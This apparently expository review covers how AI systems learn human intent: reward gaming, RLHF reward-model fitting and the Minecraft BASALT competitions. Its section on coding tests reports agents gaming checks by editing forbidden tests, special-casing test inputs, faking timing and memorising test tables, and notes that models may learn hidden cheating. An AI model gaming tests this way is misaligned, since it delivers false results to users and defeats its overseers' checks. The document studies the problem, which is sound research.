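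Step 2 concerns tasks without a crisp specification, so Go is not a counterexample. The rules of Go define winning, so any win an agent finds counts. Dota gives the sceptic more support. OpenAI's agents trained partly on hand-chosen points for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold, which are proxies much like the targets in CoastRunners. But the engineers could check whether a given set of points led to more wins. Someone who corrects a reward function for pictures of scenic waterfalls has no final result to check. They have to look at the pictures, which is human feedback in the proposal's broad sense.

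Patching a reward function also becomes harder as agents improve. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error, one that a weaker algorithm would never discover. The same reward function may therefore work for one agent and fail for a more capable one.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves a limit on what patching a written reward can guarantee. A written reward is unhackable if an agent can never increase it by switching to a policy that is worse by the true reward. Suppose the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions partly at random, and the two rewards don't rank all policies identically. Then the written reward can be unhackable only if one of the two is constant, meaning it is the same whatever the agent does. Any imperfect patch therefore leaves some way to score more while doing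 worse, though training may not find it. If the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, there are always unhackable pairs of rewards that rank the policies differently and in which neither reward is constant.

How much this matters in practice is an empirical question. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes in its formal model that the true reward is "too complex to codify exactly", so its results don't show whether careful designers write one that is close enough.

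### Models that cheat on coding tests

Written reward functions ought to work well in programming, because programmers routinely write tests that run a piece of code and check its output. AI developers use such tests as verifiable rewards, and several groups have measured how often AI agents pass them, or try to, without completing the task.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered tests so that they contradicted the written instructions, for example by requiring a function that recognises prime numbers to reject 7. They told coding agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the leading models of 2025, cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects when a single expected answer was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On small, self-contained problems with one wrong answer, it cheated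 on only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised the exact test and returned whatever would pass.

Ignorance could explain the behaviour of the boat in CoastRunners, which had no concept of a race, but it does not explain some of the cases in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3 wrote code that found the answer the scoring program had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that its solution seemed to take almost no time. When METR asked whether this fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. METR's human testers, who could earn more money by scoring higher, almost never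 did anything comparable.

The models gain nothing from scoring well in METR's evaluations, so METR takes their cheating as a sign of what earned high rewards in training. If that is right, o3 is like a worker who knows a contract's unwritten terms but has learned that nobody enforces them. METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs across one broad collection of tasks, but in every run of one AI research task. On that kind of task, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which may have made it easier to find a way to cheat.

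The same studies suggest that designers can fix much of this. On the small problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% with stricter instructions. On the large software projects, stricter wording only reduced the rate from 66% to 54%, but it dropped to 9% when the agent could flag a faulty task for a person and stop. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating but worsened performance on honest tasks. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in ten runs out of ten. Clearer instructions didn't help, but describing the situation more fully reduced the number to three. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that strict warnings reduced cheating on security challenges across 22 models from about a third of attempts to under a tenth, although a few models cheated more after the warnings.

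Newer models give a mixed picture. Anthropic's April 2026 report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, as summarized in *Reward Hacking*, found that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20% when its instructions discouraged cheating. In November, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reported that nearly every model tested searched for the answers to some programming tasks, mostly the hardest ones, instead of working them out. Gui had removed the answers beforehand, so these were only attempts.

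The lowest figures come from a tracker that the safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, whose 25 scenarios cover more than coding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places. This gap suggests that frequent cheating is avoidable, but a low rate may miss cheating that is well hidden. METR warned in 2025 that if developers simply penalise the cheating they detect, models may learn to cheat in ways that are harder to spot.

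Step 2 is therefore too strong if it means that every written reward for a fuzzy task leads to bad behaviour. A more plausible claim is that a written reward will probably have gaps, so designers can't rely on it without continuing to look for them.

The coding results also show that a precise check is not enough to prevent gaming, because an agent can pass a set of tests without doing what the tests were for. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system. Agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not the tests that used the features together, as the written description required. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The cutoff for the largest tenth of gaps between the two scores rose by about 27 percentage points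 for every tenfold increase in program size.

Much of that gap could come from unfinished or clumsy work, and stronger models had smaller gaps. But one agent that had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. A win at Go is the goal itself, but tests only sample what a compiler should do, because people also want it to work on programs they haven't written yet.

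## How a system learns intent from human feedback

People can supply plenty of evidence of what they want besides a written reward, which is all that step 3 of the argument requires. Step 4 is the claim that a system can learn from this evidence well enough to do the task. To learn from it, the system needs a way to infer what a person wants from what the person does.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a method that covers most kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice. The person had several options, and was more likely to take one the better it served what they want:

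$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, $c^*$ is the one the person chose, and $r$ is a guess at the reward they have in mind. As in the lava example, $\beta$ represents how good the person is at choosing. The function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a route across a room but not a sentence or a button press. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which rewards would make the person's choice likely. The lava calculation is a special case in which the designer chose one reward from all those they could have written.

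Suppose a robot with muddy wheels is heading for a rug and its owner switches it off. The owner had two options, to press the switch or to do nothing. Pressing it means that the robot stays where it is, and doing nothing means that it drives over the rug. The robot can therefore conclude that its owner would rather have it stand still than cross the rug, and should avoid the rug when somebody turns it back on. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of feedback:

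| Feedback | What the person does | What they could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Shows one route across a room | Show any other route |
| Comparison | Picks one of two videos | Pick the other |
| Correction | Pushes a robot's arm higher | Push it some other way |
| Instruction | Says "avoid the rug" | Give a different instruction |
| Praise or criticism | Criticises a result | Praise it |
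| State of the world | Leaves a carpet spotless | Leave footprints on it |

Some feedback needs careful interpretation. If you tell a robot not to go into the water, it could obey by never moving. But you could have told it to stay where it was, so a robot that considers the instructions you didn't give will keep moving on dry land. People also tend to praise or punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so praise for a clumsy robot may only mean that it was less clumsy than usual.

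The last row of the table is the strangest because nobody is trying to tell the robot anything. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) points out that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a carpet is spotless even though crossing it would be a short cut, people have probably been walking round it. In tests, robots used such clues to infer side effects to avoid and even some tasks to do. Robots that rely on these clues would miss preferences that people have done nothing to satisfy, such as the preference for breathable air.

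The method can also go wrong if the robot is mistaken about which options the person had. For example, a gardener might show a robot the long way round a lawn because the gate is locked. A robot that assumes the gardener could have crossed the lawn will conclude that they dislike walking on grass. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand. Step 4 therefore depends on whether the system's assumptions about people are roughly true.

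### Comments and comparisons

Written comments on finished work can be very informative, but somebody has to turn "the argument lacks evidence" into a better argument. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, used a public collection of human ratings to try to measure how much comments add. A choice between two replies contained most of the information needed to recover which one people preferred overall, and scores and comments added only a little. Comments were more useful for explaining what was wrong with a reply and why raters disagreed.

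CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found a way to get that kind of detail with little extra time. Raters picked the better of two long answers and also highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticking boxes to say why. This took 455 seconds per pair on average, only 9% longer than picking alone, presumably because reading took most of the time. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced a new pair, with the improved version marked as the better one.

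Human judges preferred the model that learned from these rewrites to one that learned from the plain choices. It scored 169 points higher on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a lead of that size means winning about 73% of the time. But the experiment was small, with 277 annotated answers and four judges, and the plausible range for the lead is 4 to 247 points.

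Most large projects still rely mainly on plain comparisons, according to the survey. Comparisons are quick to collect, and people make them more consistently than they give scores. Christiano and colleagues showed raters pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and the raters took three to five seconds to answer. Raters could also call the clips equally good. If they said they couldn't compare them, the researchers discarded the pair.

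### Fitting a reward model

Once a developer has collected pairs, the next job is to fit a reward model. The developer needs a rule that connects the model's scores to people's choices, and nearly everyone uses one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the common choice. If the reward model gives outputs $A$ and $B$ the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

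$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

This is the formula from Jeon and colleagues with two options and $\beta$ set to 1. It works like chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose two agents have each filmed a waterfall, and the reward model gives the first video a reward of 2.0 and the second 1.0. The model then predicts that a rater will prefer the first video with probability $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 0.73.

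Then a rater watches both. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicted the answer, and training tries to make it small:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

If the rater picks the first video, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, using natural logarithms. If the rater picks the second, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training widens the gap between the two scores a little when the rater agrees with the model and narrows it when the rater disagrees. The adjustment is about 2.7 times as large after a disagreement because the model's prediction was further off.

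Over many raters, these pushes balance when the gap in scores matches how often people prefer the first video. Suppose 73 out of 100 raters prefer it. The average loss is then 0.58 with a gap of 1, compared with 0.69 if the model scores the videos equally and 0.86 if it is overconfident, with a gap of 3. A reward model can therefore learn roughly *how much* better one video is from people who only say which is better.

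The method needs people to be a bit inconsistent. If every rater always picked the first video, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the two videos' predicted rewards grew, and the data would set no limit on that gap. Christiano and colleagues partly dealt with this by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This assumption lowers the prediction of 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95.

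The scores have no natural zero, since adding 100 to both doesn't change the formula's result. A score of 2.0 therefore means only that people will probably like a waterfall better than one with a score of 1.0, not that it is scenic. Developers set the zero by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero.

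### Training against the reward model

The developer can now train the policy to produce outputs that score well. Since the reward model is only a proxy, the usual precaution is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the output. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that output under the current policy, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

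For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and one summary of an article scores 3.0, but the policy is 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.6 and the summary's final score is 2.4. A second summary scores only 2.5, but the policy is just as likely to write it as the starting model, so there is no penalty and its final score of 2.5 is higher than the first summary's.

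Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty stops the policy from settling on one kind of output and keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model has learned to judge. A very strict penalty would stop the policy from learning anything, so developers have to find a setting by trial and error.

Even with a penalty, the policy gradually starts to produce kinds of output that nobody has rated, so the developer collects new comparisons of its latest outputs, updates the reward model and trains the policy again. Christiano and colleagues tested training without this step by collecting all the feedback at the start. Agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of what makes for good play, because the early agents had never played well enough to show the rest.

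Researchers call feedback "offline" when they collect it once and "online" when they keep collecting it as the policy changes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes an online method that also tracked where the reward model was uncertain and asked about pairs likely to reduce that uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched what an offline method achieved with 200,000. The team expects, by extrapolation, that the advantage will reach a factor of 1,000 after a million comparisons.

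A larger model, itself trained on real human feedback, made all of those comparisons in place of human raters, and it picked its answers using the Bradley–Terry formula. Its choices therefore followed exactly the pattern that the reward model assumed. The study is good evidence that fresh comparisons are much more useful than stale ones, but it doesn't show how well the method handles real people's quirks.

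Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs, as CH-Wang and colleagues did. This is simpler, but Asghari and colleagues could not make it perform comparably to their own method.

### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues' backflip is weak evidence for step 4, since the researchers had only their own taste to judge it by. Most of their 2017 tests, however, used tasks that already had a reward function. The researchers hid this function from the agent, trained the agent on comparisons, and then used the function to score the result.

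On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. Contractors who knew nothing about the method made most of the comparisons, after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons gave mixed results. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent did better than one trained in the same way on the real score, because raters gave it credit for progress toward overtaking other cars. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

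So agents could recover a hidden goal from people's choices alone, at least when the goal was simple. But these goals were precisely specified, which made it possible to check whether the agents had recovered them.

Stiennon and colleagues moved to a task without a precise specification: summarising posts from the discussion site Reddit. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries and used them to train language models. Raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained on this feedback to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43%.

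Part of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries. After adjusting for length, their preference rate fell by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The researchers also didn't have the budget to test what the same amount of labour would have achieved if people had written excellent summaries for the model to imitate, so the experiment doesn't show that comparisons are the best use of raters' time.

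The experiment does allow a direct comparison between the learned reward and a written one, ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. On summaries from the models that had only imitated people, ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time. On summaries from the model trained with feedback, ROUGE did no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with raters 62% of the time. When summaries were selected for a high ROUGE score, quality stopped improving sooner and at a much lower level than when they were selected for a high score from the reward model. This supports steps 2 and 4 together, because the learned proxy stayed useful for longer than the written one.

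With an early version of the reward model, light training improved the summaries, but stronger training made them worse even as the predicted score kept rising. Eventually, people preferred the summaries that the reward model scored lower. This is called over-optimisation. It is the same kind of failure as the boat in the lagoon, except that the reward was learned rather than written by hand.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the recipe to almost anything that OpenAI's customers typed into its GPT-3 language model. About 40 contractors wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. They also ranked four to nine of the model's outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, which is an efficient way to collect comparisons because ranking nine outputs produces 36 pairs. The researchers then trained the model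 against the reward model, with the usual penalty, and mixed in some ordinary text because otherwise the model got worse at unrelated tests such as translation.

Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should only use information from the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's, 21% of the time against 41%. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

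The customers' prompts also give some support to step 1. Only about 18% were classification or question answering, which are easy to mark automatically, while about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of tasks, most of them easy to mark. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times out of five.

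It was not clear whose intent InstructGPT had learned. The contractors had to guess what each customer wanted, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say the model was aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, liked its answers about as much as the first group did, so the model had not simply learned the preferences of a few individuals.

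### Learning from an expert's comments

Anyone who can read can compare two short summaries, but few people can tell a good research plan from a bad one, and they have little time to do it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies fuzzy tasks where experts can judge outputs well but can review only a few.

The study used two such tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for a proposed project in AI alignment. It trained on about 300 real proposals. Each plan had to be detailed enough to carry out, and the experiment had to take about a week. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert, because the study needed far more judgments than people could have supplied. It read each output, wrote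 a critique and gave a score out of 100.

Ye and Benton first had the expert mark everything, which took on the order of 100,000 judgments. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured what percentage of these gains other methods could recover with less marking by the expert. These methods used a *weak grader*, a model about as capable as the one in training, to do most of the marking, and used the expert's comments only to improve the weak grader.

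In one group of methods, they put guidance based on the comments into the weak grader's prompt, usually as a rubric. After every 50 training steps, they asked the expert to score 100 new outputs. If the expert's scores had clearly dropped, the model was over-optimising against the weak grader, so they stopped, collected new comments and wrote a new rubric before continuing. They checked often because they found over-optimisation hard to undo.

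The other group of methods retrained the weak grader on the expert's critiques. The retrained graders were harder to exploit, so Ye and Benton collected new critiques every few hundred steps instead of watching for a drop.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader without help | 8% of the gain | 39% of the gain |
| Rubrics in the grader's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
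| Grader retrained on critiques | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rubrics helped with stories, although nearly all the benefit came from the first rubric. For research plans, the weak grader did no better with rubrics than without them. Retraining worked much better than rubrics on both tasks.

The written critiques seem to have mattered more than the scores. In the story task, a grader that learned from scores alone went wrong within 200 steps after every update, while one that learned from critiques alone did as well as one that learned from both. A critique can explain why a story deserves a 62, for example because the ending comes from nowhere, and the grader can apply that reason to the next story.

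In another experiment bearing on why feedback has to be fresh, they used the grader from each round to train a new copy of the story model from the beginning. The first round's grader, which had seen only stories by the untrained model, could not produce the full gain, but the graders from the second and third rounds could.

These results are encouraging for step 4, but even the reduced number of judgments is a lot for a human expert. The smaller of the two retraining runs for research plans began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. If a researcher needed 20 minutes for each plan, the first batch alone would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. They measured success by the expert's own score, so the study shows that a model can learn to satisfy a particular judge from limited feedback, but not whether that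 judge can recognize a good research plan.

### When the evidence can be trusted

Step 4 is plausible if raters can judge the results, their mistakes are not systematic, and developers renew the feedback as the system changes. The experiments provide quite strong evidence that feedback needs to be renewed, but they mostly assume the other two conditions.

Ye and Benton say they are concerned with tasks on which experts can give good feedback, so their choice of alignment research as an example is debatable. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests on weaker models, and that interpreting it takes difficult judgement. A plan for a week's experiment is probably easier to assess than a conclusion about whether a model is safe, so both groups could be right about the tasks they have in mind.

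Random mistakes do little harm. Suppose raters stop paying attention one time in five and pick a waterfall by tossing a coin. The share who pick the first video drops from 73% to about 68%, and the gap in scores shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.8, but the first video still scores higher.

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for a bias that raters share. If raters tend to choose whichever waterfall is taller, even when the shot is ugly, the reward model learns that height is part of what people want. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for preference learning, notes that the formula assumes people err at random, and that inference can be poor when they are irrational or biased in ways the formula leaves out. The reward model can also add a bias of its own. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' largest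 reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Estimating how often raters approve of work that is wrong requires evidence about people, which these training experiments weren't designed to provide.

While people can still tell a system's outputs apart, collecting new feedback mostly takes money and patience. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a cheaper source, writing that experts have already published. Its method learns criteria that separate the experts' text from a model's, trains the model to meet them, and repeats this until it can find no difference. The model can't learn more from the published text after that, because the text only shows it how to write as well as the experts. Comparisons between outputs can take a model past the level of human writers, as when raters preferred a model's summaries to ones people had written.

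## Evidence from the Minecraft competitions

Researchers often test learning from human feedback on games with a known score, which they hide from the agent during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft for the BASALT competition partly because these tests can be too easy. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so the game itself steers agents towards the right goal. Even agents that get no reward and only seek out what is new to them tend to score well.

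Hopper, the one-legged simulated robot, has the same problem. When researchers trained it with a constant reward, which carries no information about the task, it still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of an expert's score. A constant reward adds up for as long as the robot stays upright, and staying upright also earns a good part of the real score.

A method could therefore pass such a test without learning much from people. Minecraft players, by contrast, pursue many different goals, and an agent cannot infer from the landscape that it should make a waterfall rather than a hole in the ground. Another reason to avoid games with a known score, according to Shah, is that researchers adjust their methods until the score goes up, which can make the methods look better than they would on a task without a score.

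### The tasks and the scoring

| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a natural cave and stop inside it, without digging down to one | 3 minutes |
| Waterfall | Make a beautiful waterfall, then move to a spot with a scenic view of it and stop, which counts as taking the picture | 5 minutes |
| Animal pen | Build a pen with a gate next to a village house, and get at least two animals of one kind into it and no others | 5 minutes |
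| House | Build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place, then show it from all sides | 12 minutes |

In the last two tasks, the agent also had to leave the village unharmed, so it could not, for example, take animals from somebody else's pen.

Competitors could use any method that did not read the game's internal data. The organisers hoped that scoring entries on all four tasks would encourage general methods over a separate hand-written solution for each task.

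Raters compared the agents in pairs, with both working in the same Minecraft world, and a rating system called TrueSkill turned their choices into a skill rating for each agent on each task. It resembles the Elo scale, but it also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The organisers then converted the ratings to a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

Here $x$ is the agent's rating, $\mu$ is the average rating on that task, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. An average agent scores 0. The formula never divides by less than 1, because tiny differences would otherwise decide the contest on a task where every agent fails similarly. If $\sigma$ were 0.1, dividing by it would give a rating 0.2 above average a score of 2. An agent's final score is its average over the four tasks.

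Raters might give too much weight to something unimportant, such as the height of a waterfall. Shah and colleagues did not consider this a major problem for the contest, since competitors were supposed to aim for whatever the raters would prefer. They add that in real applications it would be important to check that raters' judgments match what is actually valuable.

### A near tie in 2021

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in the first year. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, give these scores for the top three and for the baseline that the organisers supplied:

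| | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

The baseline used behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It trains a network to predict what a person would press, given what is on the screen. On the waterfall task, the network learned to walk up to existing waterfalls but rarely made one, presumably because pouring water takes up a tiny fraction of each demonstration.

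The winning team, KAIROS, wrote code by hand for the things its agent could not learn directly from the data. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. A network learned from the demonstrations how to move around, and an image classifier, trained on about 82,000 images that people had labelled, sorted the view on the screen into twelve categories, such as caves, animals and water. A hand-written program used the classifier's output to decide what to do next. On the cave task, once the classifier was confident that the agent was in a cave, the program made the agent throw a snowball, which was how agents ended an attempt that year.

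KAIROS's win is weak evidence for hand-written code, because it owed its first place entirely to the waterfall task. On the other three tasks it averaged about −0.05, compared with 0.74 for obsidian, which learned from the organisers' demonstrations alone and used the same method for every task. The organisers say a second round of judging could plausibly have put the top three in a different order, so the 2021 result is best read as a tie between a hybrid and two systems that learned by imitation.

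The third-placed team, NotYourRL, had planned a method closer to RLHF. It trained a reward model on pairs of short clips, but ran out of time to collect human judgments and labelled the pairs by rule instead. Clips of people always ranked above clips of the agent, which always ranked above clips of an agent acting at random, and later clips ranked above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its scores did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour. The team left out the reward model and submitted an agent trained only by imitation.

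Accuracy on those labels is a poor measure of a reward model's usefulness. People play Minecraft so much better than these agents did that a network can tell them apart by almost any difference, such as how smoothly the view turns. It can do this without learning what makes a good animal pen, and it learns nothing about which of two bad attempts is better, which an agent needs in order to improve. The team thought real human judgments would probably have worked better.

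None of the top teams used live ("online") human feedback. The first contest therefore tested learning from demonstrations and labelled images fairly well, but hardly tested learning from comparisons or corrections.

### A clearer win for scripts in 2022

In the second year, competitors could start from VPT (Video PreTraining), an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft from about 70,000 hours of online video and 2,000 hours of recordings by paid players. All the agents could now navigate, and they differed mostly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. The scores below come from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). The organisers also had raters judge two skilled human players and an agent that acted at random.

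| | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| First human | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
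| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp won by a wide margin with a design much like the one KAIROS had used the year before. The team noticed that every task involves walking around, looking for something, and then doing the job. A version of VPT controlled the walking. Image classifiers and detectors, trained on roughly 26,000 labelled images, identified caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts then did the job, with separate routines for building a house's pillars, walls and door.

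Instead of writing such scripts, UniTeam had its agent search the demonstrations for the situation most like its own, copy what the person had done there, and search again when the two situations became too different. This method was better than GoUp's at finding caves but much worse at building anything.

Two teams, KAIROS and KABasalt, learned from preferences, and both won research prizes. KAIROS had replaced its hand-written program with a new method that learned from demonstrations and, using the Bradley–Terry model, from people's choices between videos of the agent. KABasalt also aimed to train a reward model on people's preferences, though its main contribution was software for connecting VPT to standard training tools. Both teams scored slightly below the baseline, which had only copied demonstrations. The difference is too small to show that using preferences lowered the scores,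 and nothing suggests that it raised them.

No agent performed nearly as well as the humans. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* announced a $100,000 prize for an agent that raters preferred to human demonstrations at least half the time on at least three of the four tasks. The best agent's average score was about 1.4 points below the lower-scoring human's, a larger gap than the one between the baseline and GoUp.

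### What the raters saw

The organisers published the 2022 judgments as a dataset, described in *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). The dataset contains 3,049 comparisons by 65 raters, who spent 273 hours on them. Raters chose the better agent, explained their choice in writing, and answered questions about particular aspects of the attempts, such as which player seemed more human.

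These extra answers show that GoUp led because its agent created waterfalls at a rate closer to that of the human players. The agent did poorly on every other aspect of the task, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. So the script handled the part of the task that a program could check but did little to make the result "scenic". This fits step 1 of the argument rather well. It also shows how much an agent can gain from the checkable part alone when its rivals can't reliably create a waterfall.

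Raters could also call a draw, and the share of draws gives a rough idea of how hard the agents were to tell apart. It was 80% in 2021, and in 2022 it ranged from 28% for caves to 44% for animal pens. Milani and colleagues warn that this drop may come from a change of raters rather than from better or more distinct agents. The first contest hired a small group of contractors, while the second recruited raters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and threw out 417 low-quality answers. The 2022 comparisons also included skilled humans and a random agent, who were presumably easy to tell apart from the rest. Each score only compares an agent with the others in its own contest, so GoUp's 0.73 doesn't mean that it was better than the 2021 winner.

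### Learning from video in 2026

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Mirror, an agent for these tasks that has two parts. A video model, trained on about 2,900 hours of people playing Minecraft and then on recordings of the specific task, predicts what the screen would show next if a person were playing. A second network works out which keys and mouse movements would produce that screen. This network starts by pressing buttons more or less at random and learns from what each one does. Mirror therefore learns what the task is entirely from videos of people playing, without a reward function or any record of what they pressed.

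After five hours of play in the game, Mirror was much better than earlier agents at finding caves, and it made waterfalls as often as GoUp's scripts did:

| | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The agents made one attempt in each of 11 worlds, so 36% is four successes. Four newer models that take instructions in words found caves in 36% to 45% of attempts and never made a waterfall. No agent that learned its behaviour completed a pen or a house.

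Ryu and colleagues judged success by a fixed rule instead of using human raters, although the organisers had chosen the task because it was hard to specify precisely. They counted a waterfall as a success if the agent had poured its water and the waterfall was in view at the end. In 2021, a reader had suggested to Shah that parts of the tasks could be scored automatically. Shah replied that the organisers could have based a check on game data hidden from competitors, but hadn't thought of any tasks of that kind that they liked as much.

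The check is a reasonable test because nobody trained Mirror to pass it, so training gave it no incentive to exploit the check's gaps. But an ugly waterfall would still get full marks. The result is good evidence that an agent can learn from demonstrations what kind of thing to do, but much weaker evidence about whether it can learn to do it beautifully.

### Whether hand-written code beat human feedback

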